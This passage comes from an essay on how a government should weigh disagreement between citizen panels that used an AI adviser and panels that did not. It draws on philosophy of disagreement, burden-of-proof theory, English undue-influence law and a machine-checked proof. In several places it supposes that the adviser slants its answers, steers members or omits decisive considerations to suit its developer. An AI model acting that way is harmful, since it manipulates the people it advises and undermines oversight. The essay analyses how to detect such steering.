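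Christensen replies that moving to the middle is the right response to one piece of evidence, the disagreement, but doesn't excuse earlier mistakes. Someone who misread the original evidence still has a poorly supported belief. He agrees with Kelly that an onlooker who has read the evidence correctly, and then hears that one person is at 20% and another at 80%, should end up below 50%, because the 20% opinion confirms the onlooker's own reading. An organiser who has studied the question is in this position, and may have reason to move less than the members do.

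Philosophers still dispute the conciliatory view. *More Hope for Conciliationism* argues that the view probably follows if higher-order evidence should affect people's beliefs about the original question, but accepts that this is still open. The view also seems to undermine itself, because many capable philosophers reject it and, by its own standard, their disagreement should make its defenders less confident in it.

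### Judging the other side's reliability

All of this depends on how reliable each side should think the other is. Under Christensen's *independence principle*, people should judge that reliability without relying on the reasoning behind their own view. Otherwise an assisted member could dismiss the unassisted panels' opinion by arguing that the trial is justified and the panels failed to see this, and anyone could dismiss any number of experts in the same way.

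The principle does allow people to consider how carefully they reached their view. Suppose one of the friends at the restaurant works out the bill on paper, checks it several times with a calculator and always gets $43. The other seems to do the same and announces $45. Two people who were both this careful would almost never get different answers, so the disagreement probably has an unusual explanation, such as one of them joking or not paying attention. The first friend knows that she isn't doing either but can't be as sure about the other, so she can stay confident. She could have planned this reasoning before seeing the bill, so it does not assume that $43 is right.

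Assisted members might similarly say that they had better information. But if they believe this because the adviser told them how the particles behave, they are relying on part of what is in dispute. The adviser may also have shaped their views about which scientists to trust and which objections are serious. If it steered them on those questions too, judging the unassisted panels by those views is not an independent check on the adviser.

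Elga's answer to a common objection makes this problem worse. Critics say that the conciliatory view would make people give up nearly all their political and moral convictions, since intelligent people disagree about them. Elga imagines Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. Ann does not have to treat Beth as equally reliable, because she thinks Beth is also wrong about related questions, such as whether humans have souls. Elga thinks that if Ann sets aside her views on all these questions, there is no fact about how reliable she considers Beth.

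That would protect an adviser's influence, because the more related opinions it changed, the less panels using it would have to listen to anyone who had not used it. Elga notes that people whose outlook has changed abruptly, as in a religious conversion, may distrust their earlier selves. An assisted member who now thinks their earlier opinions were foolish may be in the same position.

Christensen doubts that Ann has so little to go on, since she still knows that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. The panels have better evidence than Ann does, because the organiser assigned people to them by lot, so before the event nobody had reason to expect either side to judge the question better. That evidence doesn't depend on anything the adviser said, but it leaves open whether a weekend with this adviser makes people more reliable or less.

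The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five kinds of evidence that, according to Alvin Goldman, can help a novice recognise an expert: the arguments on each side, agreement from other experts, assessments of the experts' competence (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. An AI adviser may be good at arguing, and other models may agree with it because they share its slant. Its track record is harder to fake. Suppose questions with known answers show that when the two kinds of panel disagree about a fact, the assisted panels are right three times out of four. If they then disagree about whether the trial could affect rainfall, both sides, including unassisted members who have never used the adviser, should be about 75% confident in the assisted panels' answer. Because the record covers only factual questions, it would not show who is right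 about consent.

Kelly rejects the independence principle itself. He imagines someone who knows a great deal about the Holocaust meeting a person who denies it happened. If the first person has to set all that evidence aside, there may be too little left to justify dismissing the denier. Similarly, assisted members might have to set aside their evidence against the rumour about poisoned rain. If nobody in the other rooms had checked the rumour, assisted members could still point that out, because it concerns how people formed the belief. Christensen admits that it is unclear how much reasoning people must set aside, and tentatively suggests setting aside only the disputed steps. Both sides could then still rely on any part of the booklet that neither questions.

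### Beliefs with irrelevant causes

Someone might use a *debunking* argument against one side's view instead of comparing the two sides' reliability. Such an argument tries to undermine a belief by showing that its cause is unconnected with its truth.

In 1961, the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose to study at Oxford instead of Harvard. He later noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation mostly accepted the distinction between analytic statements, which are true because of what their words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic statements, whose truth also depends on the world. Those trained at Harvard mostly rejected it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen concluded that he accepted the distinction, in some sense, because he had gone to Oxford. This worried him, because having gone to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction sound.

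Nearly every belief has some cause of this kind, so such causes can't always be a reason for doubt. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, explains when they are, using an imaginary experiment. Participants watch a short video and then read data that convince them that pet therapy helps chronically ill elderly patients. Afterwards they learn that, for half of them, the video contained hidden cues that made them misread the data. A participant who doesn't know which half they were in should become less confident, because there is a 50% chance that their reading was distorted. They can't dismiss that chance by replying that pet therapy works and that they were lucky to see it. The experimenter has no particular reason to suspect that anyone manipulated her, so she doesn't need to become less confident.

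Vavova argues that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. She rejects the stronger demand that they revise it unless they can independently show that they are *not* mistaken. Nobody could meet that demand for all their beliefs at once, so it would lead to doubt about everything.

Cohen probably had reason to worry, because he considered the two universities equally good. If there is a fact about the distinction, one of them was teaching its students a false view, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard. He would have had less reason to worry if he had learned, for instance, that Harvard's leading philosopher was exceptionally charismatic and that students there were more likely to adopt their teachers' views uncritically. Kelly adds that Cohen should not give much weight to the number of people on each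 side, since many of them took their view from their teachers, just as twelve panels may take theirs from one adviser.

The lottery put the panel members in a position like Cohen's. If the draw had gone the other way, an assisted member would probably have given a lower rating and an unassisted member a higher one. Without independent evidence about whether the adviser helps or misleads people, members of both groups have some reason to be less confident.

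To discount the other's view, each side needs evidence about how the other was influenced. A critic who says "You only support the trial because an AI told you to" has identified a cause, but the AI may have told the supporters something true and important. To debunk their support, the critic would have to show that the AI's influence did not depend on good reasons, for example by showing that it moves people just as far when it argues for the wrong answer. A critic who says "You only oppose the trial because nobody told you the facts" likewise has to identify the missing facts, check that they are true, and show that learning them changes the minds of similar people. A member who objects that nobody asked the other countries may already know every fact in the adviser's notes.

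Even if one of these claims is true, the other side may still be wrong. If the adviser slanted its answers and the unassisted panels believed a false rumour, both averages are suspect, and so is the compromise of 57. Kelly gives a similar example, in which two people misread the evidence and settle on 80%.

It may also be that neither side has made a mistake. Some philosophers think the same evidence can justify more than one opinion, which is especially plausible when the question involves values. Vavova replies that people can still violate their own standards. If a member has always insisted on the consent of everyone affected, and drops this requirement only for the trial the adviser favours, they have reason to worry even if others could reasonably support the trial.

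### Taking a moral conclusion on trust

Suppose the evidence favours the adviser, and an unassisted member moves to 64 on trust. Taking the adviser's word about particles would be like taking a forecaster's word about rain. But taking its word that the trial is morally acceptable seems different, even to people who think moral questions have correct answers. Sarah McGrath examines this difference in *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009). Pure moral deference means relying on someone else for the moral verdict itself, not just for the facts behind it.

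In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat and comes to believe that it is wrong only because a trustworthy friend tells her so. Hills accepts that Eleanor may know that it is wrong, but argues that she lacks moral understanding, which includes being able to explain why it is wrong and to work out what the same reasons imply in similar cases. Without this understanding, she can do the right thing but not for the reasons that make it right.

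One reply is that understanding the reasoning matters less for a collective decision. People who depend on the monsoon mainly need the panel to be right about the trial, and would gain little if it understood its reasoning but reached the wrong conclusion. Governments already make decisions that no single member could fully explain.

The reply is convincing if there is good independent evidence that the adviser is reliable, but such evidence is scarce for moral verdicts. Elga points out that if a normally trustworthy forecaster predicted a rain of eggplants, we would conclude that the forecaster was crazy. Members can likewise reject an absurd moral verdict, but they need some understanding of their own to recognise a subtler error.

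The conciliatory view itself involves some moral deference. An unassisted member who moves from 50 to 57 only because the other side disagrees can give their own reasons for the 50 but not for the extra 7 points. The organiser could therefore ask everyone for two ratings, one based on their own reasons and one that also takes the disagreement into account. The second may be the better guide to what to do, but any later comparison of the panels should use the first, because once members have moved towards each other, their agreement is no longer independent evidence that they are right.

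## Which side should have to explain the difference

A member can hold two ratings, but the government that commissioned the panels must either permit the trial or refuse it. It may have to choose before anyone has explained the 14-point difference, in which case the side with the burden of proof loses.

### Producing evidence, persuading, and how much is enough

Walton's *Burden of Proof* (1988) defines a burden of proof as how strong an argument one side needs to reasonably persuade the other. In one of his examples, a customer says that a dry cleaner lost her dress. She has no receipt and the cleaner's books have no record of the dress, so the judge rules for the cleaner. The judge's argument from a lack of evidence is legitimate because the customer had to prove that she left the dress. She would have committed a fallacy if she had argued that the cleaner must pay because he couldn't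 prove she hadn't left it.

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for more than one duty, as Walton and Macagno explain in *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010). The *burden of persuasion* stays with one party throughout a trial, and that party loses if the court remains in doubt. The *burden of production* is the duty to offer evidence on a particular point, and it can pass back and forth. The *standard of proof* is how convincing the evidence has to be, ranging from a "scintilla" to proof beyond reasonable doubt. Most civil cases need only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that one side's case is more convincing than the other's.

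Walton and Macagno borrow an example from the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore to show that the same thing happens outside court. A landowner wants an investor to put money into his property, and someone else opposes it. The investor will invest only if he learns that the property is profitable. If he stays in doubt, he won't invest, and the opponent gets the outcome he wanted without having to argue for it.

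The government is in the investor's position, but it needs to be convinced both that the trial should go ahead and that the adviser changed members' minds for good reasons. These are separate questions, but they are easy to confuse because the assisted panels were more in favour of the trial. If those panels had finished at 36 instead of 64, a rule against trusting assisted panels would have helped the trial, while a rule against taking risks with the atmosphere would still have counted against it.

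### The case for burdening the assisted side

The argument for making the assisted side explain the difference starts from the fact that members can't see why the adviser mentioned one study and left out another, and its developer may not know either. Usually, the people who can get at the evidence should have to produce it. Here, the organiser has the transcripts and the instructions, and the developer has the model, while an outside critic has none of these.

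Human moderators are opaque too, and in one respect an AI adviser is easier to investigate. Researchers can rerun it a thousand times on the same question to see which way its answers lean, which they can't do with a person. Opacity is therefore a good reason to make the assisted side hand over its records and allow tests, but a weaker reason to presume that its conclusion is wrong.

The adviser may also serve its maker's interests. *DeliberationBench* mentions fears on both the political right and left that the other side will gain undue influence through particular models. How much this matters depends on the question. A company that sells chatbots has an obvious stake in what a panel concludes about regulating them, but probably little stake in whether someone releases a few particles into the upper atmosphere.

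Another premise is that one adviser can influence every panel at once, so its slant would not average out as the slants of twelve different moderators would. This is the most solid premise, because it holds even if the developer is honest and the slant is accidental.

Finally, a government that wrongly refuses a trial can permit it later, but it can't undo an irreversible step that it wrongly permitted. *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* makes the related argument that people considering an action that would be extremely risky if some claim were false should usually need stronger evidence to accept the claim than to reject it. This applies more to full-scale geoengineering than to a small trial. It also depends on the action and not the adviser, so it would count in the assisted panels' favour if they had warned against an irreversible step.

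Together, the premises show that an error on the assisted side could be hard to detect, widespread and harmful, but not that such an error is likely or that the unassisted panels are any more reliable.

### The case against

People may favour the unassisted panels simply because panels have always worked that way. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, call an irrational preference for the existing state of affairs *status quo bias*. They cite a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Each group chose among six combinations of reliability and price. Of those with reliable service, 60.2% chose what they already had, and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Of those with unreliable service, 58.3% preferred to keep it, and 5.8% chose the reliable option.

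Bostrom and Ord devised their test for debates about enhancing human intelligence. When someone thinks that raising intelligence would have bad consequences overall, Bostrom and Ord ask whether lowering it would be good. Someone who thinks both changes would be bad must believe that the present level is about the best possible. Only a few of the possible levels can be better than everything near them, so it would be surprising if we were at one. Anyone who believes we are should therefore have to explain why.

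An organiser could apply the test to the amount of help panels get. Unassisted panels already have a booklet and a moderator. If critics of the adviser wouldn't expect better conclusions without the booklet, they need to explain why panels should have exactly as much help as they have now.

Bostrom and Ord discuss several possible answers. One is that adaptation may already have found the best level, as evolution probably did for the size of the heart. Organisers have had decades to improve deliberative panels, but without the option of an AI adviser, and a level that was best under old conditions may not be best under new ones. Another is that the change is risky. Bostrom and Ord reply that uncertainty can bring unexpected gains as well as losses, so it favours the status quo only if the expected losses are larger.

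A better answer for critics is to dispute what the organiser is varying. Suppose the relevant quantity is how much members have to take on trust from a single source they can't inspect. Critics would say that less of this is better, so they pass the reversal test without claiming that the present level is ideal. The test can expose a preference for the familiar, but it can't establish which description of the change is right.

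Bostrom and Ord also propose a *double reversal test*. They imagine that a poison in the water supply is about to damage everyone's intelligence, and that a safe gene therapy exactly offsets the damage. Years later the poison disappears. Few people would want to put it back to stop intelligence from rising, which suggests that the rise was never the problem. For the panels, suppose that expert witnesses become unavailable and an AI adviser exactly makes up for their absence. Someone who would keep the adviser when the experts return has little reason to object to adding one now. But someone who would remove it, because the experts can be cross-examined and the adviser's slant can't, has an objection that doesn't depend on which arrangement came first.

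A heavy burden also has drawbacks. Kaplow's *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* analyses how strong a burden of proof should be when deterring harmful acts also discourages desirable ones. If assisted panels almost never meet the burden, organisers will stop using good advisers as well as bad ones. Testing also takes time, during which the government still doesn't know whether geoengineering would work. By the end, the developer may have replaced the model, so the results would apply to an adviser nobody uses any more.

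The unassisted panels may also know less. Suppose they stayed at 50 because of a rumour about poisoned rain. If only the assisted side had to explain the difference, the unassisted result would stand by default, and the people who believed the rumour, like the opponent in Wigmore's example, would never have to defend it.

### Making both sides explain

In *Putting the burden of proof in its place*, Dare and Kingsbury (2008) argue that unequal burdens of proof are the exception. The standard examples come from law and formal debate, which they classify as discussions that don't aim at the truth. When people aim at the truth, everyone who makes a claim should normally give reasons for it. On this view, the assisted panels have to explain their 64 and the unassisted panels their 50.

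*Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* largely reconciles this with the common belief that unequal burdens are widespread. The paper separates the duty to *possess* evidence from the duty to *provide* it. Someone who remarks that dinosaurs are extinct doesn't normally have to give evidence, while someone who denies it does. This difference depends on whose turn it is to speak and can shift as the discussion goes on.

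For the panels, this means both sides need good reasons, but one may have to give its reasons first. If the booklet and the moderators' instructions are public but the adviser's are not, the organiser should publish them. If the transcripts then show that the adviser corrected a false rumour, the unassisted side has to say whether its members believed the rumour and how much it mattered.

Some theorists doubt that either side has a burden, because deliberation begins with an open question rather than a claim to defend. Godden and Wells (2022), in *Burdens of Proposing*, trace this idea to Walton and reject its strong version. They argue that anyone who proposes an option must be able to show that it is possible, and anyone who recommends it must be able to show that people should do it. Panels that report their support to a government are at least close to making a recommendation.

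It is less clear which side should have to explain the difference when the unassisted panel averages 50. Walton and Macagno distinguish a *dispute*, in which each side has a claim to prove, from a *dissent*, in which one side makes a claim and the other only casts doubt on it. A panel that averages 50 may consist of twelve people who are unsure, or of six firm supporters and six firm opponents. Unlike the unsure members, the firm opponents have a claim to defend.

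The symmetrical position is the fairest way to investigate the gap, but if both sides try to explain themselves and fail, it gives the government no way to decide.

### A burden that shifts

English courts have faced a similar problem: how to protect people from those they trust without treating all trusted advice as suspect. They set aside transactions that result from *undue influence*. The House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001) dealt with eight appeals, each involving a wife who had put up her interest in the family home as security for her husband's debts or those of his company. The wives later said their husbands had unduly influenced them.

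Lord Nicholls explained that whoever alleges undue influence has to prove it, but that proving two facts is normally enough. The complainant must have placed trust and confidence in the other party over their financial affairs, and the transaction must be one that "calls for explanation" because ordinary motives don't readily account for it. Unless the other party then produces satisfactory evidence to the contrary, the court will normally infer an abuse of that trust. This shifts only the burden of producing evidence, so the complainant still has the burden of persuasion throughout.

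Trust alone is not enough for courts to presume undue influence. If it were, Lord Nicholls pointed out, they would have to presume it behind every Christmas present from a child to a parent. The greater the disadvantage to the vulnerable person, the more convincing the explanation has to be.

The burden can shift without proof of coercion. Maitland Chambers' *Kenneth Hart & Ors v Susan Burbidge & Ors* (2013) summarises a later case in which the court found no evidence of coercion. The burden still shifted, because a woman had made transactions that called for explanation while she trusted and increasingly depended on the person who helped her with her finances.

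A similar rule for the panels would require evidence that members relied on the adviser for things they could not check, and a gap that chance doesn't readily account for. A 2-point gap, well within the standard error of 4.1, would need no explanation, like the Christmas present. If the gap were 14 points, the organiser and the developer would have to explain it, disclose the instructions and transcripts, and let outsiders test the model. If their explanation was satisfactory, anyone who still alleged steering would have to prove it. This would give some structure to the case-by-case investigations that Hewitt and colleagues recommend.

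Advice from an independent solicitor can make sure a person understands a transaction, but Lord Nicholls noted in the judgment that someone can understand it fully and still be acting under undue influence. Likewise, the assisted members' good quiz scores would not be enough to clear the adviser.

The analogy with undue influence fails in several places. Courts ask whether a decision was a person's own, and Lord Nicholls confirmed that undue influence can occur even when the transaction isn't disadvantageous. A government mainly needs to know whether the panels' conclusion is sound, and an adviser can steer people to a conclusion that happens to be right.

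Cancelling the result also has a different effect from cancelling a gift. A court that sets aside a gift returns the property to its owner, but a government that sets aside the 64 is left with the 50, which may be based on a rumour.

Penalizing silence can also hurt the wrong people. In a nineteenth-century case that Lord Nicholls cites, a father persuaded his inexperienced children to secure his mortgage debts with their future inheritance. He didn't appear in court to explain himself, and he lost. A developer that refuses to explain its adviser may lose a customer, but the people who would have benefited from the trial lose more.

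Finally, judges know roughly what people ordinarily do for their families, but the government can learn what panels ordinarily conclude only from the unassisted panels, whose reliability is part of the dispute. And if the effects of steering and information cancel out, the assisted and unassisted panels will reach the same conclusion, leaving no difference to explain. The government can therefore use the undue influence rule to decide who should produce evidence, but should not rely on it to decide which conclusion to accept.

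### How sure is sure enough?

That decision depends on what is at stake. Let $p$ be the probability that the assisted conclusion is sound, $G$ the gain from rightly accepting it, and $L$ the loss from wrongly accepting it, both compared with not accepting it. Accepting is worthwhile on average if

$$pG > (1-p)L, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{L}{L+G}.$$

Suppose the government uses the 86% from the earlier tests as its value for $p$:

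| Loss compared with gain | Probability needed | Is 86% enough? |
|---|---|---|
| $L = G/4$ | 20% | Yes |
| $L = G$ | 50% | Yes |
| $L = 3G$ | 75% | Yes |
| $L = 9G$ | 90% | No |

With $L = G$, the government needs only a preponderance of the evidence. With $L = 9G$, accepting would lose $0.4G$ on average ($0.86G - 0.14 \times 9G$). In the top row, the gain is so much larger than the loss that the burden falls on anyone who wants to refuse. The formula gives the unassisted side no inherent advantage.

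The stakes also determine whether further testing is worthwhile. Suppose another independent test would give a reassuring result with probability 0.8 if the conclusion is sound and 0.3 if it isn't. With $L = 9G$, a reassuring result would raise the probability that the conclusion is sound from 86% to 94%, which is enough for the government to accept it. Allowing for the chance of a bad result, the test is worth about $0.3G$, so the government should run it if the loss from delay is smaller than that. With $L = G$, the test isn't worthwhile, because a bad result would lower the probability only to 64% and the government would still accept the conclusion.

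Changing the stakes may be easier than changing the probability. If a smaller trial cuts the possible loss from $9G$ to $1.5G$ and the gain from $G$ to $0.5G$, the loss is three times the gain. The required probability then falls to 75%, which the existing evidence meets.

The 86% is the probability that information rather than steering explains the gap, which is not quite the same as the probability that the conclusion is sound. If the tests tend to fail together, the figure falls to 77%. If error on the unassisted side is a third possible explanation, and also leaves the assisted conclusion sound, the figure rises to about 93%. All three figures exceed a threshold of 50%, but whether a threshold of 90% is met depends on which assumptions the government makes.

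People will also disagree about $L$ and $G$. Someone who objects to experimenting on a shared atmosphere without consent will rate the loss much higher than someone who doesn't. An adviser that steered members towards the trial may have led them to play down the loss, so the assisted panels shouldn't set the threshold for accepting their own conclusion. The government should choose the ratio before it sees either result.

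Some legal scholars reject probability thresholds as an account of the burden of proof. In *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof*, Allen and Stein argue that courts should, and do, ask which side's story is more plausible, given how coherent it is and how much of the evidence it covers. This is good advice for weighing explanations of the gap, since a real organiser's probabilities would be partly guesswork. But even the most plausible explanation may not be plausible enough to justify a serious risk, so the government also needs to consider the stakes.

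### A proof that needed no trust in its author

In October 2026, an AI met a very high burden of proof without anybody having to trust it. The question concerned 3-SAT, a standard computer science problem in which the goal is to determine whether all the conditions in a list can hold at once. Each condition specifies values for three true-or-false variables and holds if at least one of them has its specified value. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$, where $n$ is the number of variables. Researchers had used it to derive many results about which problems are hard.

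OpenAI released a proof that the hypothesis is false, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he had not verified the proof himself, but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast".

A week earlier, in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow had written that he assumes a new proof is wrong until he is convinced otherwise. He also admitted that he had given up on fully understanding some famous human proofs, and that sometimes one has to trust the authors and other readers. A machine-checked proof requires less of this trust. OpenAI's model was opaque and the company had an obvious interest in the result, but neither fact could make an invalid step pass the checker.

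People still had to confirm that the computer had checked the right statement. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, found that the Lean version correctly states the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that is still enough to refute the hypothesis. The proof settled the question, but it didn't show that the answer has any practical use. Szeider also calculated that the algorithm behind the main theorem is no better than trying every possibility unless the input has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

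Nothing comparable exists for moral conclusions. A computer could check that a conclusion about field trials follows from a list of premises, which would at least show members exactly which premises they have to accept. But members would still have to judge those premises themselves, such as one about how much risk a country may impose on another without asking.

A valid proof from true premises stays valid whatever else is true, so its author can't mislead anyone about the conclusion by leaving facts out. But moral conclusions usually depend on weighing considerations, and one more consideration can change the conclusion, so checking every reason the adviser gave would not show whether it had left out a decisive one.

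The closest substitute is probably to have critics look for gaps and errors in the assisted panels' case. Within days of the refutation, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs that other people could follow. The organiser could similarly reduce the panels' case to a few pages, remove any mention of the AI, and pay informed opponents of the trial to look for omissions and mistakes. If they found nothing, the organiser would be arguing from a lack of evidence, like the judge in the case of the dress. Walton thinks such an argument can be reasonable after a thorough search. If the FBI investigates someone carefully and finds no sign that he is a spy, it can tentatively conclude that he isn't one. How much the organiser could conclude would depend on how hard the opponents had looked.
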